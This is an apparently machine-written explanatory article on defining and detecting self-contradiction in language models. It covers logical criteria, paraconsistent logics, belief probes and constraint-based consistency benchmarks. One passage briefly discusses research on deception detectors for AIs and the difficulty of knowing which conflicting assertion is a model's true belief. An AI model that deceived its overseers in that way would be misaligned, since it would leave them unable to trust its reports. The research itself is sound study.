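# Consistency of beliefs in language models: how self-contradiction is defined and detected

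## What would it mean for a language model to contradict itself?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that continue a conversation. In the loosest sense, a model contradicts itself when it affirms two sentences that cannot both be true. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, gives an example from a study of seven models. A user repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of the replies affirmed the statement, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

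Nobody needs a theory to see that "a square has five sides" conflicts with "a square does not have five sides". Other cases do need one. Suppose a model answers yes when someone asks whether Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, and no when someone asks whether Samuel Clemens wrote it. "Mark Twain" was Clemens's pen name, so the two names are coreferential, which means that they pick out the same thing, here the same man. Written down, the model's answers come to this:

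- Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*.
- Samuel Clemens did not write *Huckleberry Finn*.

A longer version of the list adds "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens". A separate pair, "Rex is a bachelor" and "Rex is married", uses only one name.

Each of these lists is a belief store, the set of sentences or representations that an observer treats a system as holding true. Whether a store is contradictory depends on the criterion. Under a syntactic criterion, a store is contradictory if stated rules, applied to the form of its sentences, derive some sentence and its negation. With the usual rules of logic, the longer Twain list is contradictory, but the short Twain list and the Rex pair are not. Under a semantic criterion, a store is contradictory if its sentences, given what they mean, cannot all be true, so the Rex pair is contradictory. The referential criterion is a semantic criterion based only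 on which things the words refer to. Under it, even the short Twain list is contradictory, whether or not the believer knows that Twain was Clemens. Tests based on a model's probabilities or internal states can give different results again.

### Where the belief store comes from

All of these criteria require a list of sentences, and a language model does not come with one. To produce an answer, the program turns the text so far into numbers, puts them through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for every word or word-fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The intermediate numbers are called the model's activations. The arithmetic also uses billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Engineers do not enter facts, such as who wrote which book, by hand. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large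 language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us", the model's developers.

Researchers can recover some of a language model's beliefs from its internal activity. When Anthropic's team asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found activity representing "Dallas is in Texas" and then a link to "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they swapped the Texas concept for the California one, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the answer depended on something rather like a stored fact. But the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and each prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. Researchers are still far from being able to list everything a model believes.

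A language model may not have a single set of beliefs to check for contradictions. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers do not explicitly train these models to keep one coherent set of probabilities over everything they might assert. In *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, Jeffrey describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model reportedly used different internal mechanisms to handle "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red", instead of checking both against a single picture of the world. This is a second-hand report of one example, so it is weak evidence.

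Every test of consistency has to build a list of the model's beliefs before it can check them for contradictions. The simplest way is to ask the model questions and write down what it affirms. A tester can also use the model's probabilities, or train a probe on its activations, the numbers it computes internally. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as truth, from those numbers.

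Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used many replies to infer a model's degree of belief about a single case. They took 500 cases in each of three domains, one of them medical records of people who might have kidney disease, and made 16 different requests about each case. Some requests were for a probability, others for a decision (should this patient have a test?) or a response to a bet. They inferred one number between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used the number inferred from some replies to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the withheld replies correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse. It therefore seems fair to assign a strong model a single credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability, on a yes-or-no question,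 but for a weak model the number may summarise very little.

Conflicting answers alone don't show what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, observe that it is easy to catch a model contradicting itself but hard to tell which assertion is its true belief. With people, actions can help settle the question. If a man says the ice is safe but refuses to step on it, his refusal suggests that he doesn't believe what he said, but a model that only produces text doesn't provide this second kind of evidence.

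### Sentences in a box

The idea that a believer holds a list of sentences is older than language models. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to have a sentence with that meaning, in an inner "language of thought", in one's "belief box". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates this with a robot that stores a machine-language sentence giving the chemical formula of water and retrieves it when someone asks what water is made of. The box is a metaphor. Pautz's *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire* explains that the theory requires only that the sentence play a certain role in the believer's thinking and behaviour, not that all such sentences be kept in one store. Facts stored in separate places could therefore still count as beliefs.

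Picturing beliefs as a list of sentences suits the study of contradiction because such lists can easily become inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts them with maps. Moving a mountain north on a map automatically changes its distance from the coast, whereas someone can change one sentence in a list without changing the others. It is hard to see how a single map could represent inconsistent beliefs.

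Pautz rejects the inner-sentence theory. He imagines an early hominid, without language, who gets cheese for pressing a button whenever two colour chips differ. On one trial, a malfunction changes the sentences in its belief box to "the colours are the same" and "if I press when they are the same, I get cheese". The two changes cancel out, so the hominid has the same experiences as before and would act the same way in any circumstances. In its simplest form, the theory implies that the hominid suddenly believes that red and green look alike. Pautz thinks this is plainly false and concludes that belief is a matter of experience and dispositions to act. A defender of the theory can accept the odd result or tighten the conditions for being in the box, though Pautz argues that tightening them creates other problems.

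For language models, the dispute affects whether to rely on activations or answers. If beliefs are inner sentences, activations are where to find them, and answers are only evidence about them. If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, a pattern of activations that never affects what the model does is unlikely to be a belief. Smith and colleagues take the behavioural view, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. The phrase "treats as holding true", in the definition of a belief store, is compatible with either view, and with models having no beliefs at all.

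A sentence is also different from its content, which philosophers call the proposition it expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are two sentences with the same content. A model might accept the English sentence and deny the German one, or it might only give them different probabilities, such as 0.95 and 0.7. Either way, it believes the two sentences to different degrees. This alone is a weaker fault than contradiction, because a model can lean towards both sentences, one more firmly than the other, without denying either. Philosophers disagree about whether the Twain and Clemens sentences have the same content, which causes much of the difficulty with that example.

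### What the store contains without listing it

Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. No one can store all of those sentences in memory. An explicit belief is a stored sentence, and an implicit belief is one that follows from stored sentences without being stored itself. Which consequences should count as implicit beliefs is unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one proposal that counts only what the believer could swiftly derive, but swiftness is a matter of degree, so the boundary is blurred. If every consequence counts, a child who accepts the basic rules of arithmetic implicitly believes theorems that took centuries to prove.

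This matters because a contradiction can involve implicit beliefs. The longer Twain list contains no sentence together with its own negation. The contradiction appears only when someone combines "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" with "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" to get "Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*". A tester who compares only the explicit entries will miss it. The Dallas experiment shows that a model can combine two facts in this way, but not that it will do so whenever it has both.

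A tester can also put too much into the store by mistaking a lack of acceptance for a denial. Denying a sentence means accepting its negation, but a model that merely doesn't accept a sentence may have no view on it. On the credence scale, 0 is certainty that a sentence is false, 1 is certainty that it is true, and 0.5 means that the believer finds truth and falsity equally likely. A model with a credence of 0.5 in "Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" has not denied it, so "Samuel Clemens did not write *Huckleberry Finn*" does not belong in its store. If the model is sure that Mark Twain wrote the book, this evidence shows only that it has different credences in the two authorship sentences, not that it contradicts itself.

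Models can decline to answer. Anthropic found a circuit in Claude that is active by default and leads it to reply that it lacks the information. A feature for familiar names suppresses the circuit when the question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan. Asked about an unknown "Michael Batkin", Claude declined to answer, which is different from denying a claim about him. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, Claude said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. A model can therefore make a claim without any knowledge behind it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, note that training pushes models to produce an answer whether or not they have the relevant knowledge. A questionnaire that allows only yes or no makes this worse, because it turns some of that ignorance into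 denials and then reports contradictions between guesses.

### Error, and the many meanings of "consistency"

A language model can hold false beliefs without contradicting itself. If it holds both "Mark Twain did not write *Huckleberry Finn*" and "Samuel Clemens did not write *Huckleberry Finn*", its beliefs are false but consistent. A contradiction, however, guarantees that at least one belief is false, though it does not show which one. This is useful to testers because they can often find a contradiction without knowing the right answer. To find one between a sentence about Twain and a sentence about Clemens, though, they would at least have to know that the two names belong to one man.

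A model can also answer a set of questions accurately and still contradict itself. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but its answers stayed consistent across logical and verbal reformulations of a question only 60.3% of the time. When answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the errors can be in answers to the reformulated questions, which an ordinary accuracy score doesn't include.

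Published definitions do not always separate self-contradiction from factual error. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of false output from language models, defines a logical inconsistency as contradictory propositions within a response, whether or not the response is accurate. But one type of consistency in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) requires every answer to follow from an external body of verified facts. A model could fail that requirement with a single wrong answer, even if none of its answers conflicted with each other.

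Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Some researchers tailor a definition to their own experiment, others use a very broad one, and some leave the term undefined. The reviewers sort the kinds of consistency they found into two groups, logical and informal. Logical consistency includes giving opposite verdicts on texts with opposite meanings ("negational"), giving the same verdict when two input texts are swapped ("symmetric"), and respecting chains in which X implies Y and Y implies Z ("transitive"). Informal consistency includes holding the same moral values across situations. "Factual consistency" often means that a summary agrees with the document it summarises.

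"Semantic consistency", one of the most widely used terms in this literature, means giving the same answer to texts that mean the same. It is easily confused with the absence of contradiction under the semantic criterion. A model that lacks it has treated two sentences with the same meaning differently, which is not necessarily a contradiction under that criterion. Tests of semantic consistency also leave out the Rex pair, which is contradictory under the criterion, because "Rex is a bachelor" and "Rex is married" do not mean the same. Novikova and colleagues limit their review to behaviour, so it does not cover conflicts between internal states. They warn that sampling many answers to one prompt at high randomness can mislead testers, because it makes the model produce words it would not normally use and may create inconsistency.

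"Self-consistency" has at least three meanings. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) uses it to mean that a model does not contradict itself, and distinguishes this from "alignment with reality". *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses it to mean applying the same concept in the same way across related prompts. It is also the name of an answering method that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The program works through one question several times, with some randomness, and returns the most common final answer. If seven attempts out of ten end in 42 and three in 41, the user sees 42.

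A majority vote settles disagreement among a model's attempts at a single question, but it doesn't compare answers to different questions. A model could say in all ten attempts that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, and in all ten attempts at a second question that Samuel Clemens, the same person, did not.

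## When is a set of sentences contradictory by its form alone?

To compare answers to different questions, a tester needs rules for deriving one sentence from another. Under the syntactic criterion, these rules depend only on the sentences' form. For example, modus ponens lets us derive q from "if p then q" and p, whatever p and q are about.

A derivation is a finite list of sentences in which every line either comes from the store or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. Logicians write Γ (gamma) for the store, R for the rules, φ (phi) for any sentence and ¬φ for its negation. "Γ ⊢ φ" means that some derivation from Γ ends in φ. Γ is inconsistent under R if some sentence φ and its negation ¬φ can both be derived from it. This definition covers implicit beliefs because it applies to derivable sentences as well as stored ones.

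R is usually first-order logic, the standard system for reasoning with "not", "and", "or", "if", "every", "some" and "is the same thing as".

### Twain and Rex, line by line

Here is a derivation from the longer Twain list:

1. Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. (in the store)
2. Samuel Clemens did not write *Huckleberry Finn*. (in the store)
3. Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens. (in the store)
4. Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. (from lines 1 and 3)

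Line 4 follows by substitution of identicals, the rule that if a is b, then anything stated about a can also be stated about b. Lines 2 and 4 are a sentence and its negation, so the store is inconsistent. A program could detect the inconsistency even if the names were replaced with nonsense words.

Without line 3, the rules don't produce a contradiction. The remaining lines still imply that Mark Twain is not Samuel Clemens, since one wrote the book and the other didn't. That conclusion is false, but it doesn't conflict with any of them.

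"Rex is a bachelor" and "Rex is married" are not contradictory by their form alone, because the rules of logic connect "bachelor" and "married" no more than "tall" and "hungry". If the tester adds "no bachelor is married", then "Rex is not married" follows, and the store is inconsistent. The tester can add this sentence either as another of the believer's beliefs or as a rule about English. The choice hardly matters for bachelors, because nearly every English speaker accepts the sentence. It is harder to say whether "no whale is a fish" is a rule about words or a discovery in zoology. Someone who believes that whales are fish has contradictory beliefs about Moby Dick only if the tester treats that sentence as a rule about words.

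### Why checking pairs is not enough

No two sentences in the longer Twain list conflict. The contradiction needs all three. The simplest case of this kind is the set {p, if p then q, not q}. Let p be "it rained" and q be "the match was cancelled":

- "It rained" and "if it rained, the match was cancelled" are both true if it rained and the match was cancelled.
- "It rained" and "the match was not cancelled" are both true if the teams played in the rain.
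- "If it rained, the match was cancelled" and "the match was not cancelled" are both true if the day was dry and the match went ahead.

Two of the three sentences imply "the match was cancelled" by modus ponens, which contradicts the third, "the match was not cancelled". A program that compares answers two at a time will miss this contradiction.

Comparing sentences three or four at a time can still miss a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) describes the "paradox of the preface", in which an author believes every claim in a carefully researched book but also believes that the book contains at least one mistake. If the book makes 300 unrelated claims, the author's 301 beliefs are inconsistent, but any 300 of them could all be true together. The encyclopedia counts this author as rational, which suggests that an inconsistent set of beliefs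 is not always a defect.

To find out whether a store is inconsistent, a tester only has to check the whole store once, not every subset, though that check can be hard. Adding sentences never removes a derivation, so if any subset is inconsistent, the whole store is too.

### Derivations and interpretations

Failing to find a contradiction doesn't prove that there is none. To prove that the short Twain list is consistent, logicians use an interpretation. An interpretation specifies a collection of things, which of them each name refers to, and which of them each predicate is true of. Words such as "not" and "every" keep their usual meanings, but everything else can vary.

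Suppose "Mark Twain" names Alice, "Samuel Clemens" names Bob, and "wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" is true of Alice only. Then both sentences in the short list are true. The rules of first-order logic are sound, so they never lead from sentences that are true under an interpretation to one that is false under it. Since a sentence and its negation are never both true under one interpretation, no derivation from the short list can reach a contradiction. The same method works for the Rex pair if "Rex" names a dog with a tail, "bachelor" is true of dogs, and "married" is true of anything with a tail.

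Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that first-order logic is also complete, which means that if a sentence is true under every interpretation that makes the whole store true, it can be derived from the store. Soundness and completeness together imply that a store is consistent under these rules exactly when some interpretation makes all its sentences true.

The completeness theorem's condition resembles the semantic criterion, on which a store is contradictory if its sentences cannot all be true, but the two count different interpretations. The theorem's condition includes interpretations in which "Samuel Clemens" names Bob. Under the semantic criterion, words keep their actual meanings, so "bachelor" applies only to unmarried men. Under the referential version, "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" must both name the man who had those names. No interpretation that meets this requirement makes the whole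 short Twain list true, yet no contradiction can be derived from the list.

A tester can make the contradictions in these cases derivable by adding "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" and "no bachelor is married" to the store. In arithmetic, no such list of additions is enough. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, implies that if a program can list the axioms of a true theory of arithmetic, some truth about the whole numbers can't be derived from them. Someone who accepts those axioms but denies that truth has beliefs that can't all be true of the whole numbers, even though no contradiction can be derived from those beliefs.

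### How hard is it to check?

Suppose a store contains only sentences built from simple ones with "and", "or", "not" and "if". It is consistent if some way of making each simple sentence true or false makes everything in the store true. With 30 simple sentences, there are over a billion ways to do this. Deciding whether any of them works is called propositional satisfiability, and Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that this problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that always found solutions quickly would also lead to quick solutions for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method. Programs can still check many large stores, because the hardest cases are unusual.

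In first-order logic, which includes "every" and "some", no program can correctly decide for every store whether it is consistent. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed this in 1936. A program can generate derivations one after another, and it will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. If there isn't, the program may run forever, and a tester watching it cannot tell whether the store is consistent or the program just hasn't found the contradiction yet.

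This matters to anyone who wants to certify that a large body of beliefs is free of contradiction, though not to a tester with three sentences about Mark Twain. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly notes that methods for removing inconsistent information from databases cannot guarantee success.

### Believers who miss consequences

Full first-order logic is a demanding standard for a real believer. In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed an influential account of belief based on possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could be. On this account, someone believes whatever is true in all the worlds that fit their beliefs, so they believe every logical consequence of what they believe. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. *Belief and Incompleteness* illustrates the problem with chess. Because chess is finite, its rules settle whether White can force a win from the start.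 A logically omniscient player who knew the rules would know the answer, but no actual player could do the calculation.

The assumption of logical omniscience also implies that people contradict themselves in ways they have no chance of noticing. Before Bertrand Russell found his paradox in 1901, some mathematicians assumed that every condition defines a set. It takes only a few lines to derive from this that the set of all sets that are not members of themselves both is and isn't a member of itself. By the standard of full logic, these mathematicians' beliefs were inconsistent even before anyone derived the contradiction.

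Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, responded by keeping Hintikka's account only for implicit belief. For explicit belief, Levesque replaced possible worlds with "situations", which may leave a sentence unsettled or make it both true and false. In a situation where p is both true and false and q is not true, p counts as true, and so does "if p then q", which logicians read as "not p, or q". A believer who does not rule out this situation can explicitly believe both sentences without explicitly believing q.

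This blocks omniscience by allowing for situations in which it both rained and didn't rain. That is a strange explanation for missed conclusions, because people who miss them are usually tired, hurried or thinking about something else. In Levesque's logic, anyone who explicitly believes p also still explicitly believes "p or q" for every q that the language can express, so some inferences remain unlimited. Lorini and Romero, in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, use a simpler division between the sentences in an agent's belief base and whatever can be deduced from them.

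Konolige instead put the limits in the agent's inference rules. In *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (thesis 1984, book 1986), an agent has a set of starting beliefs and its own inference rules, which may not derive all the consequences of those beliefs. The agent believes everything it can derive by applying its rules any number of times. Suppose that Ann and Ben both hold the three sentences of the longer Twain list, but only Ann has the rule of substitution. Ann's beliefs then include both "Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" and its negation, while Ben is consistent under his own rules because they don't let him derive both.

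Judging agents by their own rules makes it easy for poor reasoners to pass. An agent with no rules is inconsistent only if it stores both a sentence and its negation. The right choice of rules depends on what the tester wants to know. Ben's own rules show whether he could notice a contradiction, while the full rules show whether his beliefs could all be true. Language models are also harder to judge by their own rules because nobody can write those rules down.

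In *A computational model of belief*, Kaplan and Schubert (2000) raise another problem with Konolige's model. When an agent learns something that conflicts with its beliefs, the model can only add the new sentence to the old ones, whereas a sensible agent would drop something. Kaplan and Schubert replace the list of rules with a "belief machine", which has one procedure for taking in sentences and another for answering yes or no when asked whether it believes one. A belief machine can give up "the cup is full" when told that the cup is not full.

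They also point out that a machine could easily avoid affirming an outright contradiction by answering no to any sentence of the form "φ and not φ". The same machine might still answer yes to both "φ" and "not φ" when asked about them separately. A tester therefore learns little by asking a language model whether the cup is both full and not full, and should instead ask in separate questions whether it is full and whether it is not full.

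### What the criterion leaves to the tester

The syntactic criterion is attractive because a tester can apply it without knowing any facts about the world. All the premises are the believer's own beliefs, and anyone can check the derivation line by line.

Judging by form alone makes the result depend on wording. "Rex is a bachelor" contradicts "Rex is married" only with an added rule that bachelors are unmarried. "Rex is an unmarried man" contradicts it without that rule, although most people would say that it describes the same situation. Wording can also produce false alarms. "The bank is open" and "the bank is not open" have contradictory forms, but both can be true if they refer to different branches. Before applying any rules, the tester has to look beyond form to decide which words mean the same thing on each occasion.

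Whether a set of sentences is contradictory also depends on which definitions and background facts the tester adds. Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, imagine a man called Hal who says that 26 has exactly four factors and is prime. Hal has contradicted himself if "prime" has its usual meaning, a number with exactly two factors. But Hal thinks that "prime" means "one less than a cube", and 26 is one less than 27, which is 3 cubed. By his definition, his only mistake is about what the English word means.

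In another example from Tancredi and Sharvit, Mary writes on a test that 2+2 = 1+4 and that 1+4 = 7. Substitution gives 2+2 = 7, which is wrong but doesn't contradict anything she wrote. If the tester adds the correct sum, 1+4 = 5, then 5 = 7 follows, and Mary presumably believes that 5 is not 7. Whether her beliefs are contradictory therefore depends on whether the tester may add a sum she got wrong. Tancredi and Sharvit argue that ordinary talk about belief often relies on such additions. A teacher can truly say "Mary believes that 2+2 is 5" because the teacher knows that 1+4 is 5.

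The criterion is still useful despite these objections, but "inconsistent" is an incomplete description. A test report should also state the rules, the added sentences and how the tester translated the answers, so that others can see what the result depends on.

### How everything follows from a contradiction

Classical logic, which includes first-order logic, has a further feature that causes trouble for anyone who reasons about contradictory believers. From a contradiction, every sentence whatsoever is derivable. Logicians call this explosion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* gives a derivation associated with the American logician C. I. Lewis, which William of Soissons had already found in the twelfth century:

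1. Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. (in the store)
2. Twain did not write *Huckleberry Finn*. (in the store)
3. Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, or the Moon is made of cheese. (from line 1)
4. The Moon is made of cheese. (from lines 2 and 3)

Line 3 follows because an "or" sentence is true if at least one of its parts is true. Line 4 uses disjunctive syllogism, the rule that if at least one of two sentences is true and one of them is false, the other must be true. Each step seems valid, and any sentence could replace the one about the Moon.

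In practice, people don't infer whatever they like from a contradiction. The philosopher Mark Colyvan has pointed out that mathematicians never offered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, that started from Russell's paradox. Physicists used Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom, which was inconsistent, without concluding that every claim about electrons was true. In the theory, electrons circled the nucleus without giving off energy, but the equations of electromagnetism that Bohr also relied on implied that they must.

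Explosion makes the idea of implicit belief useless for any believer with a contradiction. If implicit beliefs are all the classical consequences of the store, then someone with a single contradiction about Mark Twain implicitly believes every sentence and its negation. Tancredi and Sharvit raise this objection to Hintikka's account. Because no possible world fits Mary's sums, the account implies that she believes every sentence, including ones about imaginary numbers, which she has never heard of. In classical logic, there is also no difference between the consequences of a store with one contradiction and those of a store with a thousand, since every sentence follows from both.

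### Logics that contain the damage

A logic is paraconsistent if explosion fails in it. Using one doesn't commit a person to the view that some contradictions are true. They may just want to reason sensibly with information that contains mistakes.

One method is to add a third truth value, "both true and false", alongside "true" and "false". In the system LP, an inference is valid if it never leads from sentences that are all either true or both to one that is only false. Let "Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" be both, and let "the Moon is made of cheese" be only false. The negation of a sentence that is both is also both, so lines 1 and 2 of Lewis's derivation count as true. Line 3 does too, because its first part does. Line 4 is only false, so disjunctive syllogism is invalid. Losing that rule is a serious drawback, because people use it all the time, for instance to solve a sudoku by elimination.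 LP also loses modus ponens, for the same reason that Levesque's believer could fail to believe q.

A different method keeps the classical rules but applies them only to consistent parts of the store. Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970 that a sentence follows from a store if it follows classically from some maximally consistent subset, meaning a consistent part that would become inconsistent if any other sentence from the store were added. In the longer Twain list, each of the three pairs of sentences is such a subset. "Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" follows from one pair and its negation is in the other two, but nothing about the Moon follows from any of them.

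Peter Schotch and Ray Jennings used the same idea to grade inconsistency. The "level" of a store is the smallest number of consistent groups it can be divided into. A consistent store has level 1, and the longer Twain list has level 2. This is a crude measure. The preface author's 301 beliefs also have level 2, and so does a store with a hundred unrelated contradictions of the form "p" and "not p", because all the affirmations can go in one group and all the denials in the other.

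### Putting a language model's answers into such a logic

In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap imagined a computer that answers questions using stored information from many people, some of them mistaken. The computer might have been told that a given sentence is true, that it is false, both, or neither. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) built a version of Belnap's computer that gets its information from a language model.

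For each simple sentence, their program asks the model to verify the sentence and, in a separate request, to refute it. It repeats each request several times and takes the majority answer. The four usual results are that the model only verifies the sentence, only refutes it, does both, or does neither. The program passes the result to a paraconsistent logic called AC, in which a conclusion cannot bring in subject matter that the premises lack. In AC, Lewis's derivation already fails at line 3, where the Moon first appears.

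Allen and colleagues proved that AC's rules remain sound and complete when a language model supplies the truth values. The proof works because the logic requires only that each simple sentence have one fixed value, and the program ensures this by saving the model's first result and reusing it. The theorem therefore guarantees the reasoning steps but not the model's answers. Reusing the first result also hides any inconsistency that would appear if the program asked the model the same question again.

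The team tried the two requests on 800 question-and-answer pairs, with six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models both verified and refuted about 30% of the answers. The three larger models did neither for about 11%, and the three smaller ones for about 20%. When the program judged only the answers that a model had verified or refuted but not both, its accuracy score was about 6 points out of 100 higher than with a single true-or-false question. But it skipped 46% of the pairs, and any method that skips the difficult cases can be expected to improve accuracy somewhat.

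Allen and colleagues interpret the 30% as contradictions in the models' knowledge. Another explanation is that the request itself influences the response, so that a model tends to find fault with an answer when asked to refute it and to support the same answer when asked to verify it. The rates varied greatly between developers. In one comparison, GPT models both verified and refuted 59% of the answers, while Claude models did so for about 20%. That difference could reflect the models' knowledge or how readily they comply with a request.

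For its larger demonstration, on the safety of medicines, the team wrote 28 general rules, some deliberately false, and 200 facts about particular drugs. One false rule was that no benzodiazepine is addictive. From this and the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine, the program derived that Valium is not addictive, and GPT-4o refuted the conclusion. The program derived 712 new sentences and found 92 conflicts, including one for each of the 25 opioids that were non-addictive under another false rule. In classical logic, any one of these conflicts would have made every sentence derivable, including "Valium is safe for everyone". In AC, the conflicts did not make unrelated sentences derivable, and the program could still conclude that ibuprofen relieves pain.

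The 92 conflicts are between the team's rules and GPT-4o's answers, so they are not cases of the model contradicting itself. The logic also doesn't determine which side is wrong. The program marks "Valium is not addictive" as disputed, but a person who knows about medicines has to trace the conflict to the false rule.

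## How often do models break logical rules across related questions?

Like the medicines demonstration, many tests of the syntactic criterion check a model's answers against rules that the testers wrote. The tester asks the model separate questions, turns each answer into a sentence, and checks the sentences against these rules, called constraints, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A broken constraint shows that the model contradicts itself only if the model accepts the constraint and the sentences match its answers.

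### Counting broken constraints

Suppose a model answers five questions about dolphins. The numbers show its confidence in each answer:

- Is a dolphin a mammal? Yes (0.9)
- Is a dolphin a fish? Yes (0.6)
- Does a dolphin have gills? No (0.8)
- Does a dolphin breathe air? Yes (0.9)
- Is a dolphin a bird? No (0.95)

A tester checks these answers against five constraints:

1. If it is a mammal, it breathes air.
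2. If it is a mammal, it is not a fish.
3. If it is a fish, it is not a mammal.
4. If it is a fish, it has gills.
5. If it is a bird, it is not a mammal.

The usual measure of inconsistency is a violation rate, written τ (tau):

τ = (constraints whose condition the model accepts and whose consequence it denies) ÷ (constraints whose condition it accepts)

The model accepts the conditions of constraints 1 to 4 and denies the consequences of 2, 3 and 4, so τ is 3/4, or 75%. Its consistency is 1 − τ, or 25%. Constraint 5 doesn't count, because the model denies that a dolphin is a bird.

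The violation rate depends on how the tester writes the rules. Constraints 2 and 3 both rule out something being both a mammal and a fish, so a single contradiction counts twice. A model can also avoid violations by accepting very few statements. If it answered no to all five questions, no constraint would apply and the rate could not be measured.

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) used this rate to test Macaw, a question-answering model. They took 2,612 constraints from databases of everyday knowledge and word meanings, and asked Macaw about 85 animals and plants. Its answers satisfied 72.5% of the constraints that applied. Its main fault was accepting too many false sentences, such as "a poodle is a bathroom". It accepted about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of the sentences it accepted were true.

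### Repairing the answers at the lowest cost

Kassner and colleagues also built a program that corrects the answers. It uses weighted MaxSAT (short for "maximum satisfiability"), a method that puts a price on changing each answer and on breaking each constraint, then looks for the combination with the lowest total. In the dolphin example, let the price of changing an answer be the model's confidence in it, and let each broken constraint cost 1:

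| Answers changed | Cost of changes | Cost of broken constraints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gills to yes | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Mammal to no | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Mammal to no, gills to yes | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Fish to no | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Five yes-or-no answers allow 32 combinations, and none has a lower penalty than the one in the last row. The program therefore concludes, correctly, that a dolphin is not a fish. But if the model had been 0.9 confident that dolphins are fish, and only 0.4 confident in its answers about mammals and gills, the program would have concluded that dolphins are fish and have gills.

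The program corrected some of Macaw's errors but also introduced new ones. Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The program changed the "vertebrate" answer to no, because changing the "plant" answer would have broken other constraints, such as the one linking trees to plants. Macaw also answered correctly that a rat is not a cat, but the program changed that answer to yes. The constraints included weak backward rules, such as "if it has a tail, it is a dog, or a cat, or ...", which stop the program from satisfying every constraint by changing all the answers to no. Rats have tails and catch mice, and the weak rules based on these traits together outweighed Macaw's correct answer.

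Overall, the repair raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0%. This increase is expected because the program is designed to reduce violations, and the 96.0% measures the model and the program together. The repair also made the answers more accurate, though that does not always happen.

Putting Macaw's earlier answers before a new question also helped. Macaw answered yes when asked whether swallows have gills, but no when the question followed "swallows are not fish".

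### Whose rules are they?

A model can accept that Rex is a dog and deny that he has a tail without contradicting itself, because some dogs have no tail. It breaks only the generalisation that dogs have tails. *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs* (2024) defines the common kind of inconsistency as asserting a fact and denying one of its consequences "with respect to a given set of axioms", so whether the answers about Rex are inconsistent depends on whether the axioms include that generalisation.

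Two later systems did without the handwritten list. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of them, ConCoRD. It gets its constraints from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Macaw had answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. ConCoRD compares answers only in pairs, and no two of these three contradict each other by logic alone. The NLI model can detect a conflict between "a sparrow is a bird" and "a sparrow does not have feet" only by applying a learned rule that birds have feet, which comes from neither the tester nor the model under test.

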